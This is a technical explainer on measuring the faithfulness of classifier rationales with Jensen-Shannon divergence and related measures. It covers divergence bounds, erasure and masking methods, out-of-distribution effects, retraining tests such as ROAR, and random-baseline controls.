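In a two-class task, a fall in the predicted class's probability from 0.65 to 0.35 is as large as one from 1.00 to 0.70, and it also flips the decision. Yet its JSD is only 0.066 bits, while the fall from 1.00 to 0.70 has a JSD of 0.169 bits. These are the lowest and highest possible scores for a two-class fall of 0.30.

The limits that TVD sets on JSD explain why. A rough lower limit comes from Pinsker's inequality, which says that the KL divergence between two distributions, in nats, is at least twice the square of their TVD. The average m lies halfway between p and q, so its TVD from each of them is half of TVD(p, q). KL(p‖m) and KL(q‖m) are then each at least ½ TVD(p, q)², and so is their mean:

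JSD ≥ ½ TVD² (in nats), or about 0.72 TVD² in bits

*Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves the lower limit on JSD this way. The limit is close to the smallest possible JSD for small changes but well below it for large ones. At a TVD of 1, it guarantees a JSD of only 0.72 bits, although the JSD must then be 1 bit.

The exact minimum is the limit on guessing errors from Sason, which also appears in Sason (2015), in *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a New Inequality Relating f-Divergences*. In terms of TVD, with h as before, it is:

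JSD ≥ 1 − h((1 − TVD)/2) (in bits)

Sason gets this from a general formula for symmetric divergences, but there is also a direct route in two steps:

1. Merge all the classes that gained probability into one class and all the others into a second. TVD stays the same, and JSD cannot rise, because merging labels can only discard information. The minimum must therefore occur among two-class predictions.
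2. Hold the two-class fall fixed at 0.30 and slide it along the scale, from 1.00→0.70 down to 0.30→0.00. JSD is a convex function of the pair of distributions, a result that Briët and Harremoës credit to Gallager in 1968, so its graph along this slide is a valley. The two ends mirror each other, which puts the bottom in the middle, at 0.65→0.35, and the highest points at the ends.

The second step also gives the two-class maximum, which is the score for a fall from complete certainty. With three or more classes the score can go higher, but JSD in bits can never exceed TVD. This follows from the guessing game, where the error equals (1 − TVD)/2 and, as Hellman and Raviv showed, is at most (1 − JSD)/2.

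JSD can reach this ceiling, the total variation distance (TVD), even when the two distributions differ and share a class, although *Lectures on Entropy* states that it does so only if they are identical or have no class in common. For example, the change from (0.30, 0.70, 0) to (0, 0.70, 0.30) has a TVD of 0.30 and a JSD of 0.30 bits, while the middle class stays at 0.70. This is another change for which the fall in the predicted class's probability is zero.

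| TVD | Pinsker minimum | Exact minimum | Two-class maximum | Maximum for three or more classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.052 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.065 | 0.066 | 0.169 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.180 | 0.189 | 0.311 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.584 | 0.714 | 0.758 | 0.90 |

All the limits are in bits. The Geneva article's 0.241 lies in the lower part of the range for a TVD of 0.50. The range is proportionally much wider for small changes. With two classes, a fall of 0.10 in probability can score 0.007 or 0.052, a sevenfold difference that depends only on the starting probability. *DISCO* (2025), a paper on efficient model evaluation, shows that the same pattern, a quadratic lower limit and a linear upper limit, holds for the JSD among any number of predictions.

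Switching to Hellinger distance would not help. Sason's limits put its square between 1 − √(1 − TVD²) and TVD, and the pairs of distributions that reach the limits on JSD for a given TVD also reach these. For small changes, the squared Hellinger distance is almost equal to JSD in nats. Even for the Geneva article the two are close, with a squared Hellinger distance of 0.181 and a JSD of 0.167.

JSD's unequal weighting of equal changes in probability can be justified. A two-class classifier turns the difference between two raw scores into a probability, and near certainty the probability moves little unless that difference shifts a lot. A fall from 0.65 to 0.35 requires a shift of 1.24. A fall from 0.99 to 0.69 requires a shift of 3.80, about three times as large, and its JSD is 0.147 bits, a little over twice that of the first fall. Someone interested in what happened inside the network might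 therefore prefer JSD's weighting. Someone who acts on the probabilities, for example by sending every case below 0.50 to a human reviewer, probably wouldn't, because the fall that crosses 0.50 matters most to them and JSD gives it the lower score.

### Selecting rationales by each measure

Chrysostomou and Aletras report the most direct comparison of these measures for rationales in an appendix to their 2022 paper. For each text, they selected the rationale with the largest change, measured in turn by JSD, KL, perplexity and the fall in the predicted class's probability. They then scored the rationales each measure selected.

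| Measure used for selection | Normalised comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Normalised sufficiency (higher is better) | F1 after removal (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSD | 0.64 | 0.38 | 46.03 |
| KL | 0.63 | 0.38 | 46.40 |
| Fall in predicted class | 0.63 or 0.64 | 0.38 | 45.02 |
| Perplexity | 0.55 | 0.35 | 52.22 |

Normalised comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability, with negative falls set to zero, divided by the fall from blanking out the whole text. F1 measures how well the classifier's decisions after the rationale is removed agree with its original ones, so a low F1 means that many decisions changed. The appendix prints the results twice, and only the value for the fall differs between them. The JSD results match the four-dataset averages from the experiment in which Chrysostomou and Aletras selected the scoring method, length and type of rationale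 together.

The main text of the paper describes all the measures as performing comparably, but the appendix makes an exception for perplexity. For any one text, the entropy of p is fixed, so perplexity rises and falls with KL(p‖q) and should select the same rationale. If the code instead treated the predicted class as the single correct label, perplexity would depend only on that class's reduced probability and should select the same rationale as the fall in that class's probability. Neither reading explains a drop from 0.63 to 0.55. The most likely cause is something in the implementation, so the result is a poor reason to think that perplexity measures change badly.

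The near-tie among the other three is weak evidence about their merits, because there were few opportunities for them to differ on these tasks. Two of the datasets have two classes, one has three and one has four. In a two-class task, JSD, KL in either direction, TVD and the fall in the predicted class's probability all rank the candidates whose removal lowers that probability in the same order. They can select different rationales only when removing some candidate raises the probability, as removing "dull" did in the film review.

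The evaluation metric, normalised comprehensiveness, also favours selecting by the fall in the predicted class's probability. The metric is that fall divided by a number that is the same for every candidate from a given text, so selecting by the fall maximises it, and no other measure can score higher with the same candidates. This makes the 0.64 printed for the fall more believable than the 0.63, which would put it below JSD. The F1 results also support the higher figure, since the fall produces slightly more decision flips than JSD.

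In the experiment, selecting by JSD did almost as well as selecting by the fall, even though the test was bound to favor the fall. To find out whether it helps that JSD takes the other classes into account, researchers would need tasks with many classes and a criterion that does not come from the predicted class alone. The results come from BERT-era classifiers, but the arithmetic that limits the comparison would be the same for any classifier with so few classes.

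### JSD in the attention debate

Two well-known papers from 2019 used JSD in arguments about explanations, but neither used it to compare a classifier's predictions, so they are not direct precedents for the JSD score. Chrysostomou and Aletras nevertheless list both among earlier users of their divergence measures.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether attention weights reveal which words a classifier relied on. Attention weights over a text add up to one, so they form a distribution over words. Jain and Wallace used JSD to compare these distributions and TVD to compare output distributions. They also ran an ordinary erasure test, in which they deleted words one at a time and used TVD to check whether the words with the most attention caused the most change.

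In another experiment, they searched for attention weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by a TVD of at most 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering. They allowed more for question answering because it has many possible answers, and tiny changes to each can add up. For example, if each of 100 answers moves by 0.001, TVD is 0.05. For many texts, they found weights whose JSD from the originals was near the maximum of 0.69 nats. In a negative film review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the classifier's output at 0.01.

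Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that searching separately for each text gave the adversary too much freedom. They instead trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. The training loss combined the TVD between predictions with a KL term that favoured attention weights far from the originals, and they reported the difference in attention as JSD. On IMDb film reviews, one of these models had an average JSD of 0.405 nats from the original attention and an average TVD of only 0.014 from the original predictions. They agreed that alternative weights exist for some tasks, but concluded that they were harder to find than the earlier search had suggested.

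A high JSD means nearly opposite things in the attention debate and in rationale scoring. In the attention debate, it means that the proposed explanation changed, which is evidence against the explanation if the prediction stayed the same. When JSD is used to score a rationale, a high value counts in the rationale's favour because it means that removing the rationale changed the prediction. Serrano and Smith set the precedent for using JSD on outputs in 2019.

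### Matching the measure to the purpose

The signed fall in a class's probability is the best single measure for answering "why this class?" It is easy to understand, distinguishes support from opposition, and captures every change in the predicted distribution in two-class tasks. Decision flips suit cases where users see only the label, preferably as a rate over many texts. They are too crude for a single text, because a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip while a much larger drop from 0.99 to 0.51 does not.

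TVD is the easiest way to measure movement across all the classes, and it combines well with the fall. When the predicted class loses probability, TVD minus the fall is how much the other classes lost, in percentage points. This is 0 for the Geneva article and 0.40 for the clinical-trial example.

KL(p‖q) makes sense when the full prediction is the reference and the score should heavily penalise the near disappearance of a class it gave high probability. Medians are safer than means for summarising KL. Perplexity adds nothing to KL for a single text, and across texts it mixes the change with the uncertainty of the full prediction. Hellinger distance behaves so much like JSD that reporting both is rarely useful.

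JSD is a reasonable choice when a task has several classes, the interpretation in bits is useful, or the results need to be comparable with earlier work that used it. It should appear beside the signed fall. The entry for the Geneva article would then be "JSD 0.241 bits, fall 0.50", and the one for the clinical trial "JSD 0.266 bits, fall 0.00". For "dull" in the film review, the entry would be "JSD 0.085 bits, fall −0.25", where the minus sign shows that the word does not explain a positive verdict.

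## Removing the rationale from the text

The classifier still needs an input once the rationale is removed. Testers create this input in several ways, each of which gives a different reduced prediction q, though papers use "removing", "erasing" and "masking" interchangeably. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase et al., 2021) compares five methods: deleting the tokens, replacing them with a mask token, zeroing their embeddings, blocking attention to them, and replacing them with sampled words. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) adds soft erasure, which partly erases each token in proportion to its importance.

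### Six versions of one headline

Take the headline "Rangers sign striker as club shares jump, by Dan Moore" again, with "Dan Moore" as the rationale.

Deletion cuts out the two words, so the classifier receives "Rangers sign striker as club shares jump, by". This works on any classifier, including one that accepts only plain text. But it leaves a dangling "by" and shortens the text. When the rationale comes earlier, deletion also shifts every word after it. Without "Rangers" and "striker", "Dan" is the seventh word instead of the ninth, and models like BERT use word position.

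A tester can keep the remaining words in their original positions by replacing each removed token with a mask token. The classifier then receives "Rangers sign striker as club shares jump, by □ □", where each box is the mask token that BERT-type models saw in pretraining, when they learned to predict hidden words. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, chose masking over deletion because deletion changes the length of the text, which is itself a source of information.

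However, the model is less familiar with the mask token than it seems. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that masked language models usually train with 12% or 15% of tokens masked, while an erasure test may mask up to 100%. Later training on complete texts probably also makes the model forget what the mask token means. Some testers instead use the padding token, a filler that makes all the texts in a batch equally long. Models normally ignore padding, so a padding token they do process is likely to be even less familiar.

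Another option is to leave the token in place and set its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, to zero. This needs no special token, but nothing in normal training teaches the classifier to treat an all-zero embedding as missing information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) make the same point about pixels in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*: a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way.

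Blocking attention requires no replacement. The tester sets the attention weights on "Dan" and "Moore" to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to one again. If the two words had 0.6 of the attention between them, every other weight grows by a factor of 2.5. Serrano and Smith rescale because otherwise the weighted average that represents the document would shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training, and later measurements might not reflect the model's normal behaviour.

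The effect of blocking attention depends on where in the network it is done. Hase and colleagues hide words by blocking attention to them, and say this differs from deletion because the remaining tokens keep their original positions. Serrano and Smith blocked only the final attention layer. Earlier parts of the network have usually mixed information between words by then, so the internal representation of "by" may already contain traces of "Dan Moore". They were testing how important those intermediate representations are, which is a narrower question than whether the classifier used the words.

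For sampled replacement, a language model proposes words to fill the gap. The classifier receives complete headlines signed by, say, John Smith or Anna Reid, and the tester averages its predictions. A big advantage is that every version reads like a normal headline. Hase and colleagues used BERT to propose the words and tried 10, 25, 50 and 100 samples per text. Ten samples worked best by a small margin, but the method was still more than ten times slower than the others.

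The replacements can also bring the evidence back. If the tester hides "Rangers" and "striker", a language model that still has "sign" and "club" may well fill in another team and another player. A low score would then mean that these particular words didn't matter, but their topic, football, may still have mattered a great deal.

With sampling, the score depends on whether the predictions are averaged before or after computing the JSD. Suppose half the sampled names leave the prediction at p = (0.03, 0.80, 0.15, 0.02), and the other half change it to (0.05, 0.24, 0.67, 0.04). The JSD between p and the average prediction is 0.068 bits, while scoring each sample separately and averaging the scores gives 0.124 bits. Because JSD is convex, averaging the predictions first never gives a higher score. Anyone who reports a score from sampled words should state which order they used.

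### Soft erasure

The methods so far treat a token as either present or absent. Zhao and Aletras object that this throws away much of what a feature scoring method produces. Two methods may pick the same two top tokens and disagree about which matters more, yet a test that removes both tokens whole gives them the same score. Their alternative removes part of each token:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i, eᵢ is a random list of ones and zeros of the same length, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists element by element. Each element of eᵢ is 0 with probability aᵢ, the token's importance score, and 1 otherwise. In the base version of BERT, an embedding has 768 numbers, so a score of 0.9 for "Dan" would zero about 691 of them, and a score of 0.1 for "club" would zero about 77. To measure sufficiency, the tester reverses the probabilities, so each element is 1 with probability aᵢ and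 more important tokens keep more of their embeddings.

Soft erasure needs no cutoff, and it rarely erases a token completely, which Zhao and Aletras expect to make it more robust to unfamiliar inputs. They measured the fall in the predicted class's probability, but JSD could replace that measure without any other change. However, soft erasure tests a full list of importance scores. To test a rationale, one could keep the scores of its tokens, set all the others to 0, and average the results over several random draws.

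To compare the soft and hard versions, Zhao and Aletras counted how often each measure rated a scoring method's explanation above a random one for the same text. Across four datasets and five scoring methods, hard comprehensiveness rated the real explanation higher 39.4% of the time on average, and soft comprehensiveness 52.9%. For sufficiency, the figures were 34.9% and 46.2%. The soft versions did clearly better, but only soft comprehensiveness exceeded the 50% that a coin toss would get. Ties may explain part of this, because the measures set negative falls to zero and a tie does not count as a success.

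The results also vary a lot by dataset. On AG News, soft erasure raised the figure for comprehensiveness from 41.6% to 64.9% but lowered the figure for sufficiency from 38.5% to 29.4%. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, the figure for comprehensiveness dropped slightly and the one for sufficiency rose. This account follows the paper's table; its text reports the two decreases the other way round.

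The scale of the scores is a bigger worry. Larger scores mean more damage when the tester removes the important parts and less damage when the tester keeps them, so they help a method on both measures. If a method gave every token a score of 1, the tester would remove the whole text in one test and keep all of it in the other. The method would get full marks on both without distinguishing between tokens.

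One of the paper's examples, a news report on an Olympic softball game, is hard to interpret for this reason. A gradient-based method got 0.997 and 0.962 on the two soft measures, while random scores got 0.003 and 0.315. The gradient scores may have been better than the random ones or only larger. A tester can guard against this by scaling every method's scores to the same total for each text.

With invented numbers, the six methods might give these predictions for the headline:

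| What the classifier gets instead of "Dan Moore" | World | Sports | Business | Science | JSD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full headline, for comparison | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Nothing (deletion) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.199 |
| Two mask tokens | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.101 |
| Two zeroed embeddings | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.233 |
| Two words with attention blocked | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.144 |
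| Sampled names, predictions averaged | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.068 |
| Two partly zeroed embeddings, predictions averaged | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.092 |

The highest score is more than three times the lowest for the same rationale, headline and classifier. Four of the six methods change the decision to Business. Anyone who publishes a JSD score therefore needs to name the removal method next to it.

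### Missing evidence or damaged text

The main objection to erasure is that a JSD score may reflect the classifier's reaction to broken text instead of the loss of evidence. Classifiers learn from complete texts, so a headline that ends in "by", or in two mask tokens, is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. The classifier still returns probabilities for it, but these depend partly on how it happens to handle such input.

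The row for zeroed embeddings shows what such a reaction could look like. World and Science jump to 0.22 and 0.20, though nothing in the headline supports either. A shift towards Business would be more reasonable without the byline, because the headline mentions shares. Sports falls by almost the same amount as under deletion (0.52 against 0.50), but JSD is higher because much of the probability goes to classes that had almost none before. JSD's sensitivity to every class is usually an advantage, but here it makes the score more affected by this reaction.

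Hooker and colleagues measured how bad the problem can get with photographs. Their network classified 76.68% of intact pictures correctly on ImageNet, a large image collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with a fixed average value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels evidently still contained most of the information, so much of the first network's drop in accuracy occurred because it had not been trained on such pictures.

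A new network may also have learned to use evidence that the old one ignored, so the two figures don't separate the causes perfectly. Neighbouring pixels share much more information than neighbouring words do, so accuracy would probably not recover as well on text with 90% of its words missing.

Hase and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs not only add noise but also make a model's output depend partly on its random initial weights. Training on complete texts does little to determine how a model responds to gaps, so two copies of a classifier that started from different weights could have the same training data and accuracy and still give the same rationale different scores.

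Hase and colleagues' remedy is Counterfactual Training, in which the model also trains on copies of the texts with some tokens hidden. They tested it on short sentences from film reviews, with blocked attention as the removal method. Comprehensiveness fell for all seven explanation methods they tried, by 5.8 to 7.1 points out of 100. For LIME, it fell from 52.4 to 45.8. Sufficiency, where lower is better, also got worse for all seven, in one case rising from 3.4 to 17.7.

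The drop in comprehensiveness is consistent with part of the original score having been a reaction to gaps, but it doesn't prove it, because the retrained model may also have relied on different words. At least on these sentences, getting the model used to gaps changed the comprehensiveness scores but not the order in which they ranked the seven explanation methods.

Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) also warn, in *Noiser*, that even small edits to a text can push it out of distribution. They used soft erasure to evaluate explanations of six newer language models. Their own explanation method, which adds noise to token embeddings and records how the output changes, beat nine alternatives by a wide margin on average. However, soft erasure also corrupts embeddings, which may have given their method an advantage. A method that finds important tokens by masking would have a similar advantage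 in a test that masks tokens.

### When the gaps reveal the class

Removing tokens can add information as well as take it away. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a classifier that must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole whose position gives the answer.

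The same can happen with text. Suppose the rationale is usually the byline at the end for Sports articles and a company name at the beginning for Business articles. Two mask tokens at the end then indicate Sports. The number of mask tokens can also reveal the class if rationales for one class tend to be longer. Deleting the tokens instead of masking them hides their positions, but it still shortens the text.

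Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another on average. C is the class, M is the list of which tokens or pixels are missing, and x′ is the damaged input:

I(C; x′) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information a newly trained classifier could learn from damaged inputs. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining words or pixels, which the tester wants to measure. I(C; M) is the information leaked by the pattern of gaps alone. The last term offsets this leak only if the damaged input hides the pattern. Mask tokens are visible, so the last term is zero and the left side includes all of I(C; M). In the left-or-right example, with both sides equally likely, the remaining pixels could contribute 0 bits and the hole's position 1 bit, and a new classifier could still be right every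 time.

To measure how much real explanations leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network only on the patterns of removed pixels from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, without any pixel colours. For one explanation method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the complete pictures.

That figure doesn't carry over to text, because removed pixels can trace the outline of a ship or a horse, while the gaps in a sentence have much less shape. The leak also matters less for a JSD score on an existing classifier, which was never trained on headlines with gaps and so could not have learned that gaps at the end mean Sports. It becomes serious when somebody trains a new classifier on texts whose gaps come from the explanations.

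Rong and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAD, which replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the removed pixels are hard to detect. They ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. Without retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 with a fixed filling colour and 0.58 with ROAD. Researchers still use ROAD for images. For example, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) includes ROAD results to guard against information leaking through the shape of the removed pixels.

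*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that ROAD depends on properties of images and applies only to them. A missing pixel is usually close to the average of its neighbours, but a missing word such as "Dan" can't be recovered by averaging "by" and "Moore". The nearest equivalent for text is to sample replacement words, which is slow and can restore the removed evidence.

### Retraining on erased texts

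Hooker and colleagues answered the out-of-distribution objection with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For text, the procedure is:

1. Compute importance scores for every text in the training and test sets.
2. Mask the top 10% of tokens in each text.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked training texts, and measure its accuracy on the masked test texts.
4. Repeat with larger shares, and again with randomly chosen tokens for comparison.

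If removing the selected tokens lowers accuracy more than removing random ones, the scoring method has found tokens that matter. The new classifier was trained on texts with gaps, so gaps are not unusual inputs for it. Hooker and colleagues found that several widely used methods did no better than random under this test on three image collections.

The price is that the new classifier is not the one whose prediction needed explaining. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very probably informative to the original model too. It is harder to know what to conclude when accuracy holds up, as their own demonstration on artificial data illustrates. Each example in it has 16 features:

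x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

The class depends only on whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features contain z. All sixteen contain η, shared noise much stronger than the signal, and ε is a little extra noise. Hooker and colleagues removed the twelve features without z first, as the worst possible ranking would. Accuracy soon dropped when they kept the original linear classifier, but when they retrained, it held until all twelve were gone. They conclude that the test without retraining made a bad ranking look good.

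But a linear classifier fitted to all sixteen features will generally use the twelve, because they give a good estimate of η that can be subtracted from the other four to recover z. The original classifier lost accuracy when the twelve were removed because it relied on them for this subtraction. The retrained classifier stayed accurate because the remaining four features are enough to separate z from η. ROAR therefore measures whether the remaining data contain enough information to predict the class, whereas faithfulness concerns what a particular classifier used.

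Repetition causes a similar problem in ordinary text. Madsen and colleagues use the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose the classifier relied on "great", and the explanation correctly picks that word. After ROAR masks it, a new classifier can learn from "liked" instead. Accuracy stays high, so the faithful explanation scores poorly.

Madsen and colleagues' recursive version of ROAR recomputes the importance scores after every round of masking and retraining, while keeping the earlier masks. "Liked" should then rise to the top of the ranking and be masked in the next round. They tested four scoring methods on eight datasets with two kinds of classifier. No method was consistently the most faithful, and the results depended on the task and the classifier. On one dataset of very long and repetitive texts, only the recursive version detected that gradient scores were faithful.

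Retraining can also leak information, since the new classifier can learn from the pattern of gaps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered finished explanations of images without using the model or the data. Such changes cannot add information about the model, yet they often improved ROAR results. Blurrier explanations tended to do better, and the same happened with ROAD.

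A more basic problem with retraining is that JSD compares two predictions by the same classifier. Separately trained classifiers usually disagree a little on the complete headline, so the JSD between their predictions would be above zero even with nothing removed. ROAR measures accuracy over a whole dataset, so it cannot score the rationale for one headline.

### Classifiers that train with gaps

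Madsen and colleagues (2023) do the extra training before anyone asks for an explanation. They leave half of each training batch complete. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. They then use the same classifier for the predictions and the erasure test, so p and q come from one model, and a tester can compute a JSD score for a single text.

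Training the classifier on randomly masked texts also gives q a clearer meaning, because the classifier has to estimate the class from whatever words are left. If every token is masked, the best it can do is return the share of each class in the training data. A large JSD score then suggests that the remaining words support a different estimate than the full text does, which is much closer to what the score is supposed to measure.

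Training with random gaps also avoids the leak. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) argues, for images, that a mask chosen without regard to the image or its class contains no information about the class. When the tester later masks a rationale, the position of the gaps may well depend on the class, but the classifier has had no chance to learn the connection.

Madsen and colleagues also check whether masked texts are familiar to the classifier. They record its internal activations on randomly masked validation texts, then test statistically whether the activations for a text with its rationale masked fall in the same range. They note that this test can detect an unfamiliar input but cannot prove that an input is familiar. Across 16 datasets, scoring methods that mask tokens became consistently more faithful on these classifiers.

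This approach requires control over the classifier's training. If a company already uses an ordinary classifier, a mask-trained copy is a different model and may rely on different words. Training on text with masked words rewards a classifier for using several clues, because any one of them may be missing, so the copy might depend less on "Dan Moore" than the original did. The approach makes most sense when the mask-trained classifier is the one people will use.

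Counterfactual Training seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Hase and colleagues measured an average loss of about 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, and 1.5 on the worst. F-Fidelity, an evaluation framework presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, also fine-tunes on random masks. Anyone who uses it to judge an existing classifier again has to ask whether the fine-tuned model still relies on the same words as the original.

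### Scoring with a second removal method

Most people who want to score a rationale have an ordinary classifier and no wish to retrain it. They can still find out whether their conclusions depend on the removal method, by scoring the same rationales twice. Here are three candidate rationales for the headline, again with invented predictions behind the scores:

| Rationale | JSD after deletion (bits) | JSD with mask tokens (bits) |
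|---|---|---|
| "Dan Moore" | 0.199 | 0.101 |
| "club", "shares" | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| "Rangers", "striker" | 0.002 | 0.023 |

"Dan Moore" comes first both times, even though its score halves. The other two swap places, so the tester has no good reason to prefer either.

One headline proves little, so the check should cover a few hundred texts, with the same number of candidates for each. The tester counts how often both removal methods rank the same candidate first. With three candidates, two unrelated rankings would agree on the top one a third of the time, so 40% agreement would be a bad sign and 90% a good one. Removing the same number of random tokens under both methods gives another baseline.

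The two removal methods should have different weaknesses. Deletion shifts positions but leaves no visible gaps, while mask tokens preserve positions but leave gaps. Sampled words avoid both problems, so they make a good second method if the tester has time. Zeroed embeddings and soft erasure are a poor pair, because a classifier that reacts badly to zeros will distort both scores in the same direction. If the scoring method found its tokens by masking, at least one of the two tests should use a different removal method.

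## Comparing scores across rationales, methods and models

The rationale for the Geneva article scored 0.241 bits, but JSD has no natural threshold above which a rationale counts as faithful. That score would be impressive if the rationale were two words out of a thousand, and poor if it were half the article. The same score can also mean different things for two classifiers. To interpret a score, a tester needs to compare it with the scores from removing other parts of the text.

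### The random control

The simplest comparison is with randomly chosen words. If removing two random words from the Geneva article also scores about 0.24 bits, the score is no reason to single out "minister" and "Geneva".

Serrano and Smith included this control in their 2019 experiment on attention. Their main classifiers were hierarchical attention networks, which combine words into sentences and then sentences into a document, with attention weights at both stages. They tested only the last stage, so they removed sentences. The classes were ten question topics in the Yahoo Answers dataset and review ratings in the other three datasets, with ten ratings for IMDb and five each for Amazon and Yelp.

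For each text, they removed the item with the most attention, i\*, and measured the JSD. They then put it back, did the same with a random item, r, and subtracted:

ΔJS = JSD(p, q without i\*) − JSD(p, q without r)

A positive difference means that the top item mattered more than the random one, and the vast majority of texts had a positive difference. Negative differences tended to occur when the two items had similar attention, and nearly all were close to zero, so the ranking by attention was rarely far wrong.

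The size of the differences is less encouraging, since many were close to zero even when the top item had 0.4 more attention than the random one. On every dataset, neither removal changed the decision in about 84% to 90% of texts. Serrano and Smith found this surprising, because these networks typically choose among ten or fewer sentences. They think the likely explanation is that texts repeat information. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

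A difference near zero can also come from two low scores or two high ones. Scores of 0.02 and 0.01 differ by 0.01 bits, and so do scores of 0.45 and 0.44, but in the second case the rationale and the control both mattered a lot. The control's own score is therefore worth reporting next to the difference.

Ranking items by attention beat removing them at random, but random removal is a weak baseline, so Serrano and Smith also compared attention with better rankings. They removed items from the top of each ranking until the decision flipped. For every network that mixed information between words before the attention layer, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Attention was therefore a poor guide to what the decision depended on.

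### The same control on other tasks

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay et al., 2019) repeated the ΔJS experiment on three kinds of task. When the input was a single text, as in Serrano and Smith's datasets, ΔJS was again small even for large gaps in attention. It was substantial for pairs of texts, such as a question and a passage, and for translation.

They attribute this to attention working differently in single-text classifiers. These networks score each item without reference to a second text, so attention acts as a gate that scales each item up or down. In a pair task, the weight on a word also depends on the other text. To check this explanation, they trained networks with equal attention on every item. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point on average on the single-text tasks. On SNLI, a three-class dataset of sentence pairs, it fell by 41.8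 points from 75.7%.

Part of this contrast comes from the networks' architectures. In that SNLI model, the final layer receives a weighted sum of the words in one sentence, and the other sentence can affect the result only through the weights. Making the weights equal removes that influence, and accuracy drops to 33.9%, about what guessing would achieve. This shows that the weights carried information the network could not get any other way, but not that they explain its predictions.

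Typical JSD scores vary with the task and the classifier. A difference of 0.05 bits from the control might be unusually large for film reviews but ordinary for question answering, so a rationale and its control have to be scored with the same classifier on the same texts.

### Drawing random rationales

A rationale usually contains several tokens, so its control should contain the same number, removed from the same text in the same way. The Rangers headline has ten words and therefore 45 possible pairs, few enough to score them all. For longer texts, the tester has to sample. A rationale no better than a random draw would beat all 19 other draws only one time in 20, so the tester needs at least about 19 draws to learn much about a single text.

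Of the 44 other pairs that could be drawn at random from the headline, 16 overlap with the rationale because they contain either "Dan" or "Moore". Excluding them would test whether the rationale beats the rest of the text, which is easier than beating a random choice. "Dan Moore" is also an unbroken span, and cutting a span damages a sentence differently from cutting two scattered words, so the eight other pairs of neighbouring words are a fairer control.

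The measures in ERASER depend on the underlying model, so DeYoung and colleagues used random importance scores, averaged over ten runs, as a reference point. Their results on CoS-E, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense, and MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, show why this helps.

| Dataset and scoring method | Comprehensiveness | With random scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
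| CoS-E, attention | 0.080 | 0.072 | 0.008 |
| MultiRC, gradient | 0.077 | 0.029 | 0.048 |

Attention on CoS-E did hardly better than chance, while the gradient method on MultiRC beat chance by a clear margin, but the two results look the same without the control.

### Longer rationales

Removing more of a text usually changes the prediction more, so JSD tends to rise with the share of words removed. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) notes that *ERASER*-style comprehensiveness also "naturally increases" with this share. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) point out in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* that a rationale consisting of the entire text would do well on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency while explaining nothing.

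The simplest remedy is to compare only rationales of equal length, which takes some care when the methods produce different kinds of explanation. Sun compares methods that highlight single tokens with methods that highlight pairs of spans. Because the top few spans contain more tokens than the top few single tokens, Sun fixes the number of distinct tokens removed from each text, whatever the method, and matches the random baseline to the average of that number.

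Any fixed length is somewhat arbitrary, and the winner may depend on it. Here are invented JSD scores, in bits, for two scoring methods on the same article:

| Share of tokens removed | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Top 5% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Top 10% | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Top 20% | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Top 50% | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Mean | 0.222 | 0.200 |

Method A finds a few important words immediately, so it scores better when the rationale is 10% of the words. Method B needs more words but eventually causes a larger change in the model's output, so it scores better at 20%.

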